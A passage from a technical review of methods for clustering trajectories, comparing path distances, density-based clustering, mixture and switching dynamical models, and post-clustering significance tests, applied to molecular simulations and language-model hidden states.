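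The Hausdorff distance produces a different tree. W and Y are at distance 0 and merge first, Z joins them at 0.1, and X joins last at about 0.37. No cut of this tree separates the paths by their two orders, and changing the linkage cannot fix this, because the Hausdorff distance ignores the order of the points in a path.

The algorithm builds a tree from any matrix, even one computed from random paths, so a tree is evidence of routes only if a separate test shows that its gaps are larger than chance would produce.

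Many of the molecular studies use *Ward's linkage*, which merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. This description is exact only for Euclidean distances. Other path distances may break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way. For example, the warping cost is 1 from the one-state path (0) to (1) and 0 from (1) to (1, 1, 1), but 3 from (0) to (1, 1, 1). Average and complete linkage need only the pairwise distances, so they are a useful check on Ward's result. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) sampled 256 answers per problem from language models and grouped them by the overlap of their text, using a linkage other than Ward's.

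### Grouping by simulation method

Researchers who simulate molecules developed these methods to organise large collections of paths. In *Path Similarity Analysis*, Seyler, Kumar and colleagues (2015) combined the Fréchet and Hausdorff distances with Ward's linkage. They tested this mainly on adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens like a hinge. They generated 37 paths from its closed to its open shape, using eleven simulation methods and a straight-line interpolation.

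Paths were most similar to others made by the same method. Replacing the Fréchet distance with the Hausdorff distance did not change the groups, probably because few paths doubled back. Complete and average linkage also gave much the same groups, although one method's paths moved to a different branch. The averaged distances merged the paths into three large groups.

The researchers then made 200 paths with each of two methods. DIMS simulates the physical forces between atoms, while FRODA only enforces geometric rules such as bond lengths. The mean Fréchet distance between a DIMS path and a FRODA path was 2.9 ångströms, compared with 1.4 between two DIMS paths and 2.2 between two FRODA paths. Each method therefore produced its own group of paths, which were closer to each other on average than to the other method's paths.

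The Fréchet and Hausdorff distances are practical here because each comes from one particular pair of states, which shows where two paths differ most. For a typical DIMS and FRODA pair, the DIMS structure still had several salt bridges (attractions between oppositely charged parts of the protein) that were broken in the FRODA structure, because FRODA does not model electric charge. In a language model, the same procedure would identify a particular layer or token to examine.

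These groups reflected real differences between the simulations, but they are not evidence that the enzyme itself has two routes, because how the researchers had produced a path was the best predictor of its group. The same problem arises in hidden-state studies if researchers collect refusals with several prompt templates and the paths group by template.

The distance matrix can also reveal faulty runs. For a second protein, diphtheria toxin, nine FRODA paths were more than 5 ångströms from every other path. They had stopped short of the target shape or wandered around it, so the researchers removed them. Responses with a wrong outcome label might stand out in the same way.

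Seyler and colleagues also tested how much noise the grouping could withstand. They simulated particles sliding along two parallel channels with a low barrier between them. Without thermal noise, the paths formed two exact groups of four. At 250 kelvin there were still two groups, though one path had crossed the barrier and fitted its group poorly. From about 300 kelvin, the particles wandered through both channels as if through a single channel. The Fréchet and Hausdorff distances also began to differ from each other in this range, probably because noisy paths double back and only the Fréchet distance takes this into account.

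### Recovering known reaction channels

A more direct test is whether the groups match known routes. Li, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Trajectory Similarity and Configuration Similarity in On-the-Fly Surface-Hopping Simulation*, simulated a model of a light-sensitive plant pigment. Light excites the molecule, which then twists around one of its bonds and drops back to its lowest energy state. They cut each path at the drop and computed the Fréchet distance between every pair of paths.

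They turned the matrix into a two-dimensional map that preserved the distances as well as possible, then grouped the paths with DBSCAN rather than hierarchical clustering. DBSCAN groups points in dense areas and leaves isolated points out. It found clusters of 142 and 303 paths and left out about 2.8%. Repeating the analysis inside each cluster did not divide it further. In the smaller cluster the molecules twisted around the bond between carbon atoms 10 and 11, and in the larger one around the bond between atoms 9 and 10. Both decay channels agreed with the group's earlier work.

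When Li and colleagues followed the paths beyond the drop, each cluster split in two. The larger one split into 191 paths that returned to the original shape and 106 that formed a new one. The original clusters had grouped paths by how they reached the drop, but this further split depends on what they formed afterwards. A study of refusal routes should therefore end each token path where the refusal is settled. Otherwise the groups may reflect what the model wrote afterwards, such as whether it offered an alternative.

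Another difficulty is that, after the drop, the molecule has excess energy and can pass through highly distorted shapes. Li and colleagues warn that these shapes, rather than the decay channel, may determine the distance between two paths. The example with the sideways jump showed the same weakness in the Fréchet distance.

### Strings of visited states

Bogetti and colleagues tested their string method on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that is a common benchmark for simulations. They divided its shapes into six states and wrote 80 successful paths as strings. Ward's linkage gave two classes, an upper route with a probability of 87.5% and a lower one with 12.5%. Both classes contained short and long paths, so length alone did not determine the classes.

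An optional step shortens the strings by removing repeats. It reduces 11221112221122 to 121212, which discards how long the run stayed in each state. It can then reduce 121212 to 12, which also discards how many times the run alternated between the states. For a language model, this second reduction would erase the difference between a run that alternates three times between working and checking and one that works and checks only once. Whether to use it depends on whether repeated checking counts as part of the route.

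String methods also depend on the choice of states. If two routes pass through the same broad region, their strings may be identical. Bogetti and colleagues recommend at least three states, 50 paths and 10 recorded steps per path, and note that recording too rarely can miss important transitions.

### Visited states or their order

Santos, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Pathway representation via intrinsic structural medoids (PRISM)*, instead ignore the order of states along a path. PRISM summarises each path by a small set of representative states, which it finds by clustering the recorded states and taking the most central member of each cluster. It then compares these sets with an averaged Hausdorff distance and groups the paths hierarchically. The number of state clusters, $k$, sets how detailed the summary is and does not fix the number of routes. Santos and colleagues tried values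 of $k$ from 6 to 80, with three ways of choosing the representatives.

They used three collections of paths:

- **80 paths of alanine dipeptide.** Earlier work had identified a minority class of 20 paths with a core of 15. The ordinary Hausdorff distance often missed it. Two of the three versions of PRISM kept the core together at every $k$, and at $k = 80$ all three versions put the full 20 paths in one group.
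- **400 paths of adenylate kinase.** These were the DIMS and FRODA paths from Path Similarity Analysis. All versions separated the two methods at every $k$.
- **4,177 paths of a drug-like molecule leaving a buried pocket in a protein.** All versions settled on two groups, with 53.4% and 46.6% of the paths, by $k = 20$. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had given 52% and 48%.

On the largest collection, PRISM usually took two to three minutes on one processor core, though one version took up to about five. The earlier method took about seven. The stable percentages are encouraging, but two methods can give similar percentages while assigning different paths to each group. Comparing the individual assignments would provide stronger evidence.

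Santos and colleagues argue that order can be ignored because, in many molecular processes, the route depends mainly on which intermediate shapes the molecule visits. They accept that order-sensitive distances such as Fréchet are better when paths visit similar states in a different sequence or double back. Their third collection supports the argument, because LPATH, which uses order, had also found two classes there, corresponding to two exits from the pocket.

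This argument is weaker for language models. A model might derive an answer and then state it in one run, but settle on the answer first and then write a derivation to fit it in another. Both runs could pass through hidden states associated with "deriving" and "having an answer", in opposite orders. A distance that ignores order could group them together, even though this is one of the differences researchers most want to detect. It seems safer to start with an order-sensitive distance and use one that ignores order, like PRISM's, as a comparison.

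### Layer paths and token paths

Layer paths rarely need warping. All layer paths in a model have the same length, and each layer applies the same weights in every run, so the states already correspond layer by layer. Warping could match layer 12 of one run with layer 18 of another and hide a difference in timing. Suppose one coordinate changes from 0 to 1 once the model is set to refuse. If this happens at layer 10 for one prompt and at layer 20 for another, the distance along that coordinate, summed layer by layer, is 10, but the distance after warping is 0.

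Scaling is a second obstacle. Standardising and whitening scale each layer by its own spread or covariance, so they do not define a distance between states from different layers. Without such scaling, hidden-state norms grow with depth, which would affect which layers warping matches.

Molecular simulations provide some support for the simpler measure. Jäger and Wolf (2025), in *More sophisticated is not always better*, simulated pulling the vitamin biotin out of a protein in up to three directions, so they knew the correct groups. In some simulations they pulled at a strictly constant speed, so the time steps correspond much as layers do. They compared four measures, including warping, and found that a Wasserstein distance worked best, with a step-by-step Euclidean distance close behind. The Wasserstein distance compares how often each coordinate takes each value and ignores order. It is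 unsurprising that such a measure worked here, because pulling in different directions takes the molecule through different places. In a second, more complex protein, the Euclidean distance was enough to find meaningful groups.

Token paths are better suited to warping because answers differ in length. Warping can match a long preamble with a short one even when they take up different shares of their answers, which interpolation onto a common scale cannot do.

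In a close precedent, *LEAPP* (Hall, Sarupria and Minh, 2024) applied warping to paths in a space that a neural network had learned. The study followed individual particles in a crystallising liquid and clustered their paths hierarchically into three groups. Two groups contained particles in the core of the growing crystal, and the third contained particles at its surface. The network had no labels for core and surface, but the researchers used the particles' final structure to choose where to cut the tree, because a lower cut gave nine groups that they could not tell apart by composition.

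When we warp one token path onto another, the total distance tends to grow with the number of tokens, so long answers can look far from everything unless we divide by the length of the alignment. If we match tokens $i$ and $j$ only when $|i-j| \le w$, then $w$ must be at least the difference in length. For answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, $w$ must be at least 900, which rules out few matches. We can avoid this by limiting the difference in relative position, meaning each token's position as a fraction of its answer's length.

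### Distances between a language model's token paths

Jaca and colleagues used several of these measures in their experiment with slightly perturbed prompts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They compared the token paths mainly with cosine distance, but also with warping, discrete Fréchet and Hausdorff distances. To see how the paths separated over time, they calculated the whole-path distances inside a window that moved along both paths at the same pace, so warping could correct for differences in speed only within the window.

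In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began by choosing the same tokens. The perturbation was still present in the hidden states during this period, but the distance between the two runs sometimes shrank. Once the runs chose different tokens, the distance rose quickly and then levelled off. The separation looked like a sudden step on some measures and a gradual rise on others.

Jaca and colleagues measured divergence but did not cluster the paths into routes. Nearby paths separated on all of their measures, but this doesn't show whether the separated paths fall into a few groups or scatter in all directions. The levelling off could make clustering harder, because if most pairs of paths end up about equally far apart, the distance matrix has little contrast from which to form groups.

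They found that distances between sequences of single hidden states were often noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning, so they also averaged the states within windows of tokens and, in a separate analysis, represented each sentence of the output by one vector. Researchers looking for routes in token paths would probably benefit from similar smoothing before they compute a distance matrix, as long as the windows are short enough to preserve the order of the steps.

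## Path density and mixture models

A distance matrix compares paths two at a time. The *path density* $p(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L)$ describes how common each kind of path is in the whole ensemble, and is higher for paths with more close neighbours. If an outcome has several routes, they should appear as dense bundles separated by rarely visited states, like the two sides of the coin-toss example.

The density must describe whole paths, because a single path can pass through more than one dense region of hidden states. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied small models that reason in six hidden vectors instead of written words. In models trained with the CODI method, the vectors from 8,792 school mathematics problems fell into two dense, well-separated regions. However, the plot pools the vectors from all six steps, and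 consecutive moves in the basic CODI model mostly pointed in opposite directions. Each path may therefore jump back and forth between the two regions, in which case the regions contain alternate steps of the same paths rather than two different routes.

### Why direct estimation fails

A path through 30 layers of 4,096 numbers each is a point in a space of 122,880 dimensions. To estimate the density directly, we would count the paths near each point, but in so many dimensions hardly any path is near another.

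Suppose two routes differ by 2 units in one coordinate, and every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. The squared distance between two paths then averages 61,440 if they follow the same route and 61,444 if they follow different routes, with a standard deviation of about 250 in both cases. A path's nearest neighbours would therefore come from both routes almost equally often.

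Real hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, but nearest-neighbour estimates can get worse well below 100 dimensions. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, computed about 25,000 average layer paths in Pythia-160M, one for each token in the vocabulary that occurred often enough. Each path averages the hidden states at the places in a corpus where that token comes next. Quemy then predicted each path's next step from the steps of its 64 nearest neighbours. With 8 principal components, this beat a linear map at all 12 transitions between layers. With 32 components it did better at five, and with 64 at only one. As components were added, the neighbourhood grew from 11% to 28% of the radius of the whole cloud, so the neighbours were no longer close. Each prediction covered one layer at a time and used about 20,000 training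 paths, and most collections of refusals are probably smaller than that.

### What reduction and step-by-step models buy

Keeping 40 components per layer shrinks the path to 1,200 numbers. That is still a lot: a Gaussian distribution over 1,200 numbers has 720,600 variances and covariances to estimate. A *factorised model* avoids most of them by treating the path as a series of steps:

$$p(h_0, \dots, h_L) = p(h_0)\prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1} p(h_{\ell+1} \mid h_\ell).$$

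If each step is linear with Gaussian noise, a transition has 2,460 parameters, and every path in the ensemble helps to estimate them. The drawback is that this model assumes earlier states don't help to predict the next state once the latest one is known.

Quemy's results show how this assumption can hide routes. He fitted a model in which each layer adds a predictable push and fresh random noise, then simulated paths from real starting states. Halfway through the network, the simulated paths were only 53% as spread out as the real ones, probably because the fitted model redraws at every layer some differences that a real token keeps. When each simulated path instead reused one real token's whole sequence of prediction errors, the spread was 93 to 119% of the real spread at every layer except the last. Differences between routes also persist across layers, so a model with fresh noise can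 predict each step well and still fail to keep the routes separate.

Reducing the number of dimensions can create structure as well as remove it. Quemy built an artificial flow that was exactly linear in all 768 dimensions. When reduced to 16 components, it looked almost as curved as the real flow, because the cloud of states is itself bent.

Path density shows where paths are common, but the layers do not generally move states towards denser regions. Quemy estimated the direction in which the density rises most steeply and compared it with the actual step. The step had a component in that direction for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when he paired steps with other tokens' directions.

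### Leaving some paths unassigned

Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions without estimating the full density. DBSCAN, which Li and colleagues used on their molecular paths, applies one density threshold everywhere, which is awkward if one route is tight and another loose. HDBSCAN considers all thresholds. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which uses it to group publications by topic, explains the procedure. The algorithm computes a *core distance* $c_i$ for each item, the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, and replaces the ordinary distance with

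$$d_{\text{reach}}(i,j) = \max\{c_i,\; c_j,\; d(i,j)\}.$$

If two stray paths lie 0.5 apart in the gap between two bundles and each has a core distance of 2, their new distance is 2, so they no longer bridge the bundles. HDBSCAN then links all the paths in a tree with the smallest total length, examines the groups that appear as the threshold changes, and keeps the stable ones.

Like DBSCAN, HDBSCAN can leave paths unassigned. It can also return one cluster or none, as *Clustering without clusters* (2026) notes in its analysis of brain recordings. The paper varied the minimum cluster size from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the number of clusters and the share of unassigned points to tell separate clusters from a continuum. If the data formed a continuum, we would expect HDBSCAN to find a single core that shrinks as the settings change.

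Such a scan is worth doing because the settings affect the clustering. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on data from 12 topics, varying the minimum cluster size and the neighbourhood size. The number of clusters changed with both settings, but the median across topics never fell below 3.5.

Unassigned paths may be faulty or mislabelled runs, or they may belong to a rare route. If only three of 400 refusals follow that route and the minimum cluster size is five, HDBSCAN cannot report it as a cluster.

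### Mixture models and expectation-maximisation

A *mixture model* gives every path a probability of belonging to each group. It assumes that each path comes from one of $K$ component distributions:

$$p(\text{path}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(\text{path}),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of paths from component $k$ and $p_k$ is that component's density. The *responsibility* of component $k$ for path $i$ is the probability that the path came from it:

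$$r_{ik} = \frac{w_k\, p_k(\text{path}_i)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(\text{path}_i)}.$$

In a simple example, two routes are equally common and each path is described by one number. This number is normally distributed, with mean $+1$ on the first route, mean $-1$ on the second, and standard deviation 0.5 on both. For a path with the value 0.2, the two routes' densities are proportional to $e^{-1.28}$ and $e^{-2.88}$. Their ratio is $e^{1.6}$, or about 5 to 1, so the first route's responsibility for the path is 0.83.

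In practice we don't know the means, spreads or weights. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) estimates them along with the responsibilities:

1. Choose $K$ and starting values for all the parameters.
2. Compute every responsibility from the current parameters (the expectation step).
3. Re-estimate the parameters, counting each path in proportion to its responsibilities (the maximisation step). For one number $x_i$ per path,

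$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{ik}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)^2}{\sum_i r_{ik}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters barely change.

Suppose we have four paths with values −1.2, −0.8, 0.2 and 1.4, start from the parameters above, and keep the standard deviation at 0.5. The first route's responsibilities for them are about 0.00, 0.00, 0.83 and 1.00. These add up to 1.83, so the first route's new weight is 1.83/4, or 0.46. Its new mean is 0.85, and the second route's is −0.91. In the next round, the first route's responsibility for the ambiguous path at 0.2 drops to 0.81.

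EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one round to the next, but it may converge to a local maximum. Chen and Poor (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems*, give this as a reason for designing a different algorithm with proven guarantees. The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting points. EM also fits however many components we specify, so choosing $K$ needs a separate test.

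### Layers that repeat the same evidence

Suppose we record a second layer and the path again has the value 0.2. If the noise in the two layers is independent, the odds rise to $e^{3.2}$, and the first route's responsibility rises from 0.83 to 0.96. But if the second layer copies the first, the first value determines the second on either route, so the second layer cancels out of the formula and the responsibility should stay at 0.83.

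Hidden states are closer to the copying case, because each layer adds its contribution to a running total. Suppose all 30 layers have the value 0.2, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.9. The correct responsibility for the first route is then 0.85. A model that treats the layers as independent multiplies together the odds from all 30 and gets $e^{48}$, so it gives the second route a probability of about $10^{-21}$.

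Responsibilities near 0 or 1 are weak evidence that routes are well separated, because the mixture model may have counted the same information many times. The step-by-step model reduces this problem by scoring only the change in each layer, given the previous state.

### One label per path or one per step

If a route is a property of the whole path, the label should not change along the way. This gives a *mixture of dynamics*, in which each component has its own rule for moving from one state to the next:

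$$p(x_0, \dots, x_T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_k(x_{t+1}\mid x_t).$$

Chen and Poor study the linear version, where $x_{t+1} = A^{(k)}x_t + \varepsilon_t$ and $k$ is fixed for each path. In simulations with four systems in 80 dimensions, their algorithm recovered the systems from many fully observed paths of only 5 or 20 steps. It did this by pooling information across paths that were each too short to identify their own system. Paths may need to be longer when the state is only partly observed. The method in *Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (2023), for example, requires paths of at least $6(s+1)$ steps, where $s$ measures how many steps it takes to determine a single system. For layer paths, each route would also need a separate matrix at every layer, because the layers have different weights.

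A *switching model* lets the label change at each step. The labels are usually called *regimes*. In the switching linear dynamical system, as Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe it, the next regime $s_{t+1}$ depends on the current one through a table of probabilities $T$, and selects the rule for the next step:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij},$$

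$$x_{t+1} = A_{s_{t+1}}x_t + b_{s_{t+1}} + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q_{s_{t+1}}),$$

$$y_t = C_{s_t}x_t + d_{s_t} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, S_{s_t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is what we record, $x_t$ is an underlying state, and $v_t$ and $u_t$ are noise.

In this classic form, the time spent in a regime does not depend on where the state is. The recurrent version of 2016 removes that restriction by letting the state influence the switch:

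$$s_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{SB}}(\nu_{t+1}), \qquad \nu_{t+1} = R_{s_t}x_t + r_{s_t}.$$

The function $\pi_{\text{SB}}$ converts the numbers in $\nu$ into probabilities by considering the regimes in order. The first is chosen with probability $\sigma(\nu_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If it is not chosen, the second is chosen with probability $\sigma(\nu_2)$, and so on, and the last regime gets the remaining probability. Linderman and colleagues tested this on simulated points that circled an oval track and changed regime at particular places. The recurrent model learned to generate similar laps, while the classic one switched at the wrong places. A language model's switch from working to answering probably also depends on what it has computed, so the recurrent form seems the better starting point.

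With four labels and 30 steps, a mixture of dynamics considers four possibilities for each path. A switching model sums over every sequence of labels, as the likelihood in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) shows, and there are $4^{30}$ sequences, or about $10^{18}$. The recursive forward–backward algorithm computes this sum without listing them. The mixture is the special case of the switching model in which every regime continues with probability 1. When regimes do change, two paths on the same route may pass through several regimes, and paths on different routes may pass through the same ones.

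### Four regimes in pooled reasoning traces

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 9,800 token paths from eight models answering reasoning and knowledge questions. They recorded the final layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 steps. They kept 40 principal components, which covered about half the variance.

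A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next state ($R^2 = 0.51$). The distribution of its errors had several peaks, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a Gaussian mixture to them and chose four regimes. A switching model with four regimes reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 on new paths. In a separate comparison of variants, the full model scored 0.74, against 0.58 with a single regime and 0.35 when each regime only added a constant shift.

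The improvement suggests that one linear rule is too simple, but it may overstate the value of the regimes. The formula for predicting the next state uses regime probabilities based only on past states, yet Carson and Reisizadeh say they obtained these probabilities by forward–backward inference, which normally uses later states too. If it did so here, the regime probabilities used to predict each state were based partly on that state itself.

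The regimes are also hard to interpret as routes. The mixture model grouped individual steps, so one path can visit all four regimes. Paths have only about four steps each, which makes a recurring order hard to detect. Because the corpus combined eight models, some of the peaks could reflect differences between models. A switching model trained on Llama-2-70B's mathematics answers had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on that model and task, but 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to the same kind of problem.

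In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh used misleading prompts to push two language models towards false beliefs, with about 3,000 paths of 50 sentences each. A three-regime model predicted whether a language model would end up accepting the falsehood, with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. The regimes mostly separate acceptance from rejection, so they don't identify different routes to the same outcome.

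### Regimes before and after reasoning training

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with versions trained to reason. They used four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions and again took one hidden state per sentence. Instead of principal components, they used CEBRA, a neural network that learns to place neighbouring sentences of an answer close together. They then fitted a switching model to the result.

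Harrasse and colleagues report three properties of the regimes. The *effective number* counts the regimes, adjusted for how evenly the model uses them. *Persistence* is the probability that the next sentence stays in the same regime. *Transition structure* is the average distance between the rows of $T$ and completely random switching. It was the only property that clearly rose in all four pairs, which they interpret as more differentiated transitions.

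I think this finding is weaker than it looks. If the other regimes are equally likely at each switch, the transition structure is exactly persistence minus $1/K$. The last column shows this value, calculated from the reported averages with the effective number of regimes as $K$.

| Model | Effective regimes | Persistence | Reported structure | Persistence − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
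| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two columns agree to within 0.02, so the measure provides almost no information beyond the number of regimes and their persistence. It barely reflects which regime follows which, and we would most want to know that order when looking for routes.

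Other results are more robust. On school mathematics problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the average stay in a regime rose from 2.9 sentences to 8.7 after reasoning training, so greater accuracy cannot explain the whole change. Persistence also remained higher in the reasoning model in all 12 comparisons when CEBRA was trained on randomly chosen sentence pairs instead of neighbouring ones.

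Harrasse and colleagues found that switching between regimes raised $R^2$ by 0.04 to 0.12 over a single linear rule on two mathematics benchmarks. When they shuffled the sentences within each answer, switching made the predictions worse, so the regimes depend on the order of the sentences. But the original gains are small, and in all six comparisons they were smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model.

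In another test, they randomly reassigned the regimes' rules, and predictions became much worse. This is weak evidence of distinct mechanisms, because labels chosen to fit the data usually fit better than shuffled ones, even if the underlying process is a single smooth curve.

The regimes mostly resemble stages of an answer. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, and one regime in Qwen-1.5B contained 78% of the sentences labelled as uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as checking earlier work. Another regime collected the final answers. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clustered reasoning steps and found a similar pattern. Some clusters appear mainly at the start of answers and others mainly at the end, and their order closely follows the position of the steps. Two answers that set up a problem, calculate and check would go through the same stages even if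 they used different methods.

The persistence values also show that the regime is not a label for the whole path. Even at 0.82, the highest value in the table, a 20-sentence answer has only about a 2% chance of staying in one regime throughout.

Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on problems that a base model had failed in all eight attempts, nudging its hidden states towards the reasoning model's transitions. Qwen-1.5B then solved 60% of 50 school mathematics problems at least once in eight attempts, and the rate in the other five tests was 22 to 46%. The baseline was zero because they had selected problems the model failed, and eight fresh attempts without the nudge would probably have solved some of them. Even a real improvement would show only that the nudge affects performance, not that different regimes lead to the same answer by different mechanisms.

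Regimes could still be a useful first step. We could write each path as a string of regimes and cluster the strings, or fit a mixture in which each route has its own transition table. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) proves that hierarchical clustering with a string distance can recover the components of such a mixture when they are distinct enough and the data are plentiful.

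### Why one hidden state is not the whole state

All these step-by-step models make a *Markov assumption*, which means that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to predictions of the future. For a language model, this is only approximate if the "state" is one token's hidden state, because attention also uses what the model computed for earlier tokens. After a 32-layer model has processed 500 tokens, there are 16,000 hidden states, and a token path at one layer contains only 500 of them. Layer paths have the same problem, because each layer also uses the hidden states of other tokens.

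*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) calls text generation a textbook non-Markov process for this reason. It then recovers a Markov description by treating histories with the same possible futures as one state. This is reasonable for predicting what comes next, but it could merge two routes as soon as their possible futures become identical. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) also acknowledges that Markov chains do not capture generation perfectly, but argues that they are still informative.

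Harrasse and colleagues checked the assumption on their sequences of regimes. If it holds, applying the one-step table $T$ twice should give the observed two-step probabilities. In the reasoning models, the match was much closer than for shuffled sequences, and a model with one step of memory usually scored better than one with two. These results support the approximation for the regime labels, but not for the hidden states. The test is somewhat circular, because the procedure that assigned the labels already assumed one step of memory.

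A failure of the Markov assumption can suggest that there are multiple routes. Suppose half the paths stay in their current regime with probability 0.9 at each step, and the other half with probability 0.5. Across all paths, the probability of staying is 70%. But a path that has just stayed is more likely to belong to the first half, so its chance of staying again is 76%. A single switching model cannot represent this dependence on history, but a mixture with one label per path can. Hidden information in earlier tokens could produce the same pattern, so the dependence alone does not establish that there are two routes.

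## Testing whether there is more than one group

Most clustering methods return groups whether or not the data contain any. *K-means*, one of the most widely used, always returns $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each path to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its paths, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the within-group sum of squares, or leaves it unchanged:

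$$W_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in G_j} \lVert x_i - \bar x_j\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that describes path $i$ and $\bar x_j$ is the mean of group $G_j$.

Suppose one number describes each path, and all the numbers come from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $k=2$, k-means cuts the curve near its mean. The halves have means of about $+0.80$ and $-0.80$, so the split explains $0.80^2$, or 64%, of the variance. The standard deviation within each half is 0.60. With 50 paths in each, an ordinary t-test gives

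$$t = \frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}} \approx 13.$$

If we had chosen the groups in advance, chance would almost never produce such a value. Yet there is only one group.

### Testing a difference after clustering

The t-test is invalid here because the algorithm put the high numbers in one group and the low numbers in the other, so the means had to differ. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) simulated cases in which two clusters had the same true mean. The standard test for several variables still reported a difference in 85 to 100% of them.

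Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show that clustering half the paths and testing on the other half does not fix the problem, because we still have to assign the held-out paths to groups using the same numbers we are about to test. If the first half of the data gives a cut at 0, applying that cut to the second half again produces means of about $+0.80$ and $-0.80$.

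Held-out data help when the numbers we test are not used to assign paths to groups. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) splits each observation into two independent parts, so we can cluster on one and test on the other. For a normally distributed $x$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, we draw separate noise $e$ with variance $\sigma^2/4$ and form $x/2+e$ and $x/2-e$. But $\sigma^2$ must be the variance within a group, and *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that we would already have to know the groups to find it. Using two layers of the same path as the two parts doesn't work either, because much of the noise in one layer carries over to the next.

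*Selective inference* uses all the data and corrects the comparison instead. Gao and colleagues compute how often, among data sets that would have given these same clusters, the means would differ at least this much if the true means were equal. In practice, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means. Let $\phi$ be the distance between the means and $S$ the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. Then

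$$p = P(\phi \ge \phi_{\text{observed}} \mid \phi \in S).$$

In one of the paper's examples, the observed distance is 4 and $S$ contains every distance from 2.8 upwards, so the test compares 4 only with those distances. In the bell-curve example, sliding the halves together even slightly moves a path across the cut and changes the clusters. The observed distance is therefore close to the smallest in $S$, and the test finds nothing unusual.

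This version works for hierarchical clustering and needs a known variance. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended it to k-means, and Chen and Gao removed the need to know the covariance. Their test requires more paths in the two clusters than there are numbers per path, so if each path has 1,200 numbers, the two clusters must contain more than 1,200 paths. It also assumes that the paths are independent, so several samples from one prompt can't be treated as separate evidence.

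Even a valid p-value does not show that the paths form separate groups. If the true means of the paths are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives two clusters whose true means differ. We need other tests to show a gap between groups.

### Silhouette, gap statistic and dip test

The *silhouette* compares a path's average distance to its own group, $a_i$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b_i$:

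$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually choose the number of clusters, $k$, with the highest average. The score is undefined for $k=1$, so it cannot rule out a single group alone. For example, splitting a single bell curve into two halves gives a score of about 0.55.

The silhouette can also miss real groups in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 122,880 dimensions, where two routes differed by 2 units in one coordinate, even the correct grouping scores only about 0.00003. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) therefore reduced their gene-expression data to a few dimensions before computing silhouettes, but reducing the data can itself create or remove groups.

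The *gap statistic* adds a comparison with data that have no groups:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log W_k] - \log W_k.$$

The first term is the average over simulated reference sets, whose points are usually spread evenly over the range of the data. The usual choice is the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k)$ is at least $\text{Gap}(k+1)$ minus its simulation error. This rule can return $k=1$. However, evenly spread points lack the correlations of real data, which clustering can exploit at every $k$. That may be why John and colleagues found that the statistic kept rising with $k$ on five gene-expression data sets.

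The *dip test* checks whether a set of single numbers has more than one peak. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of the data at or below $x$, the dip is

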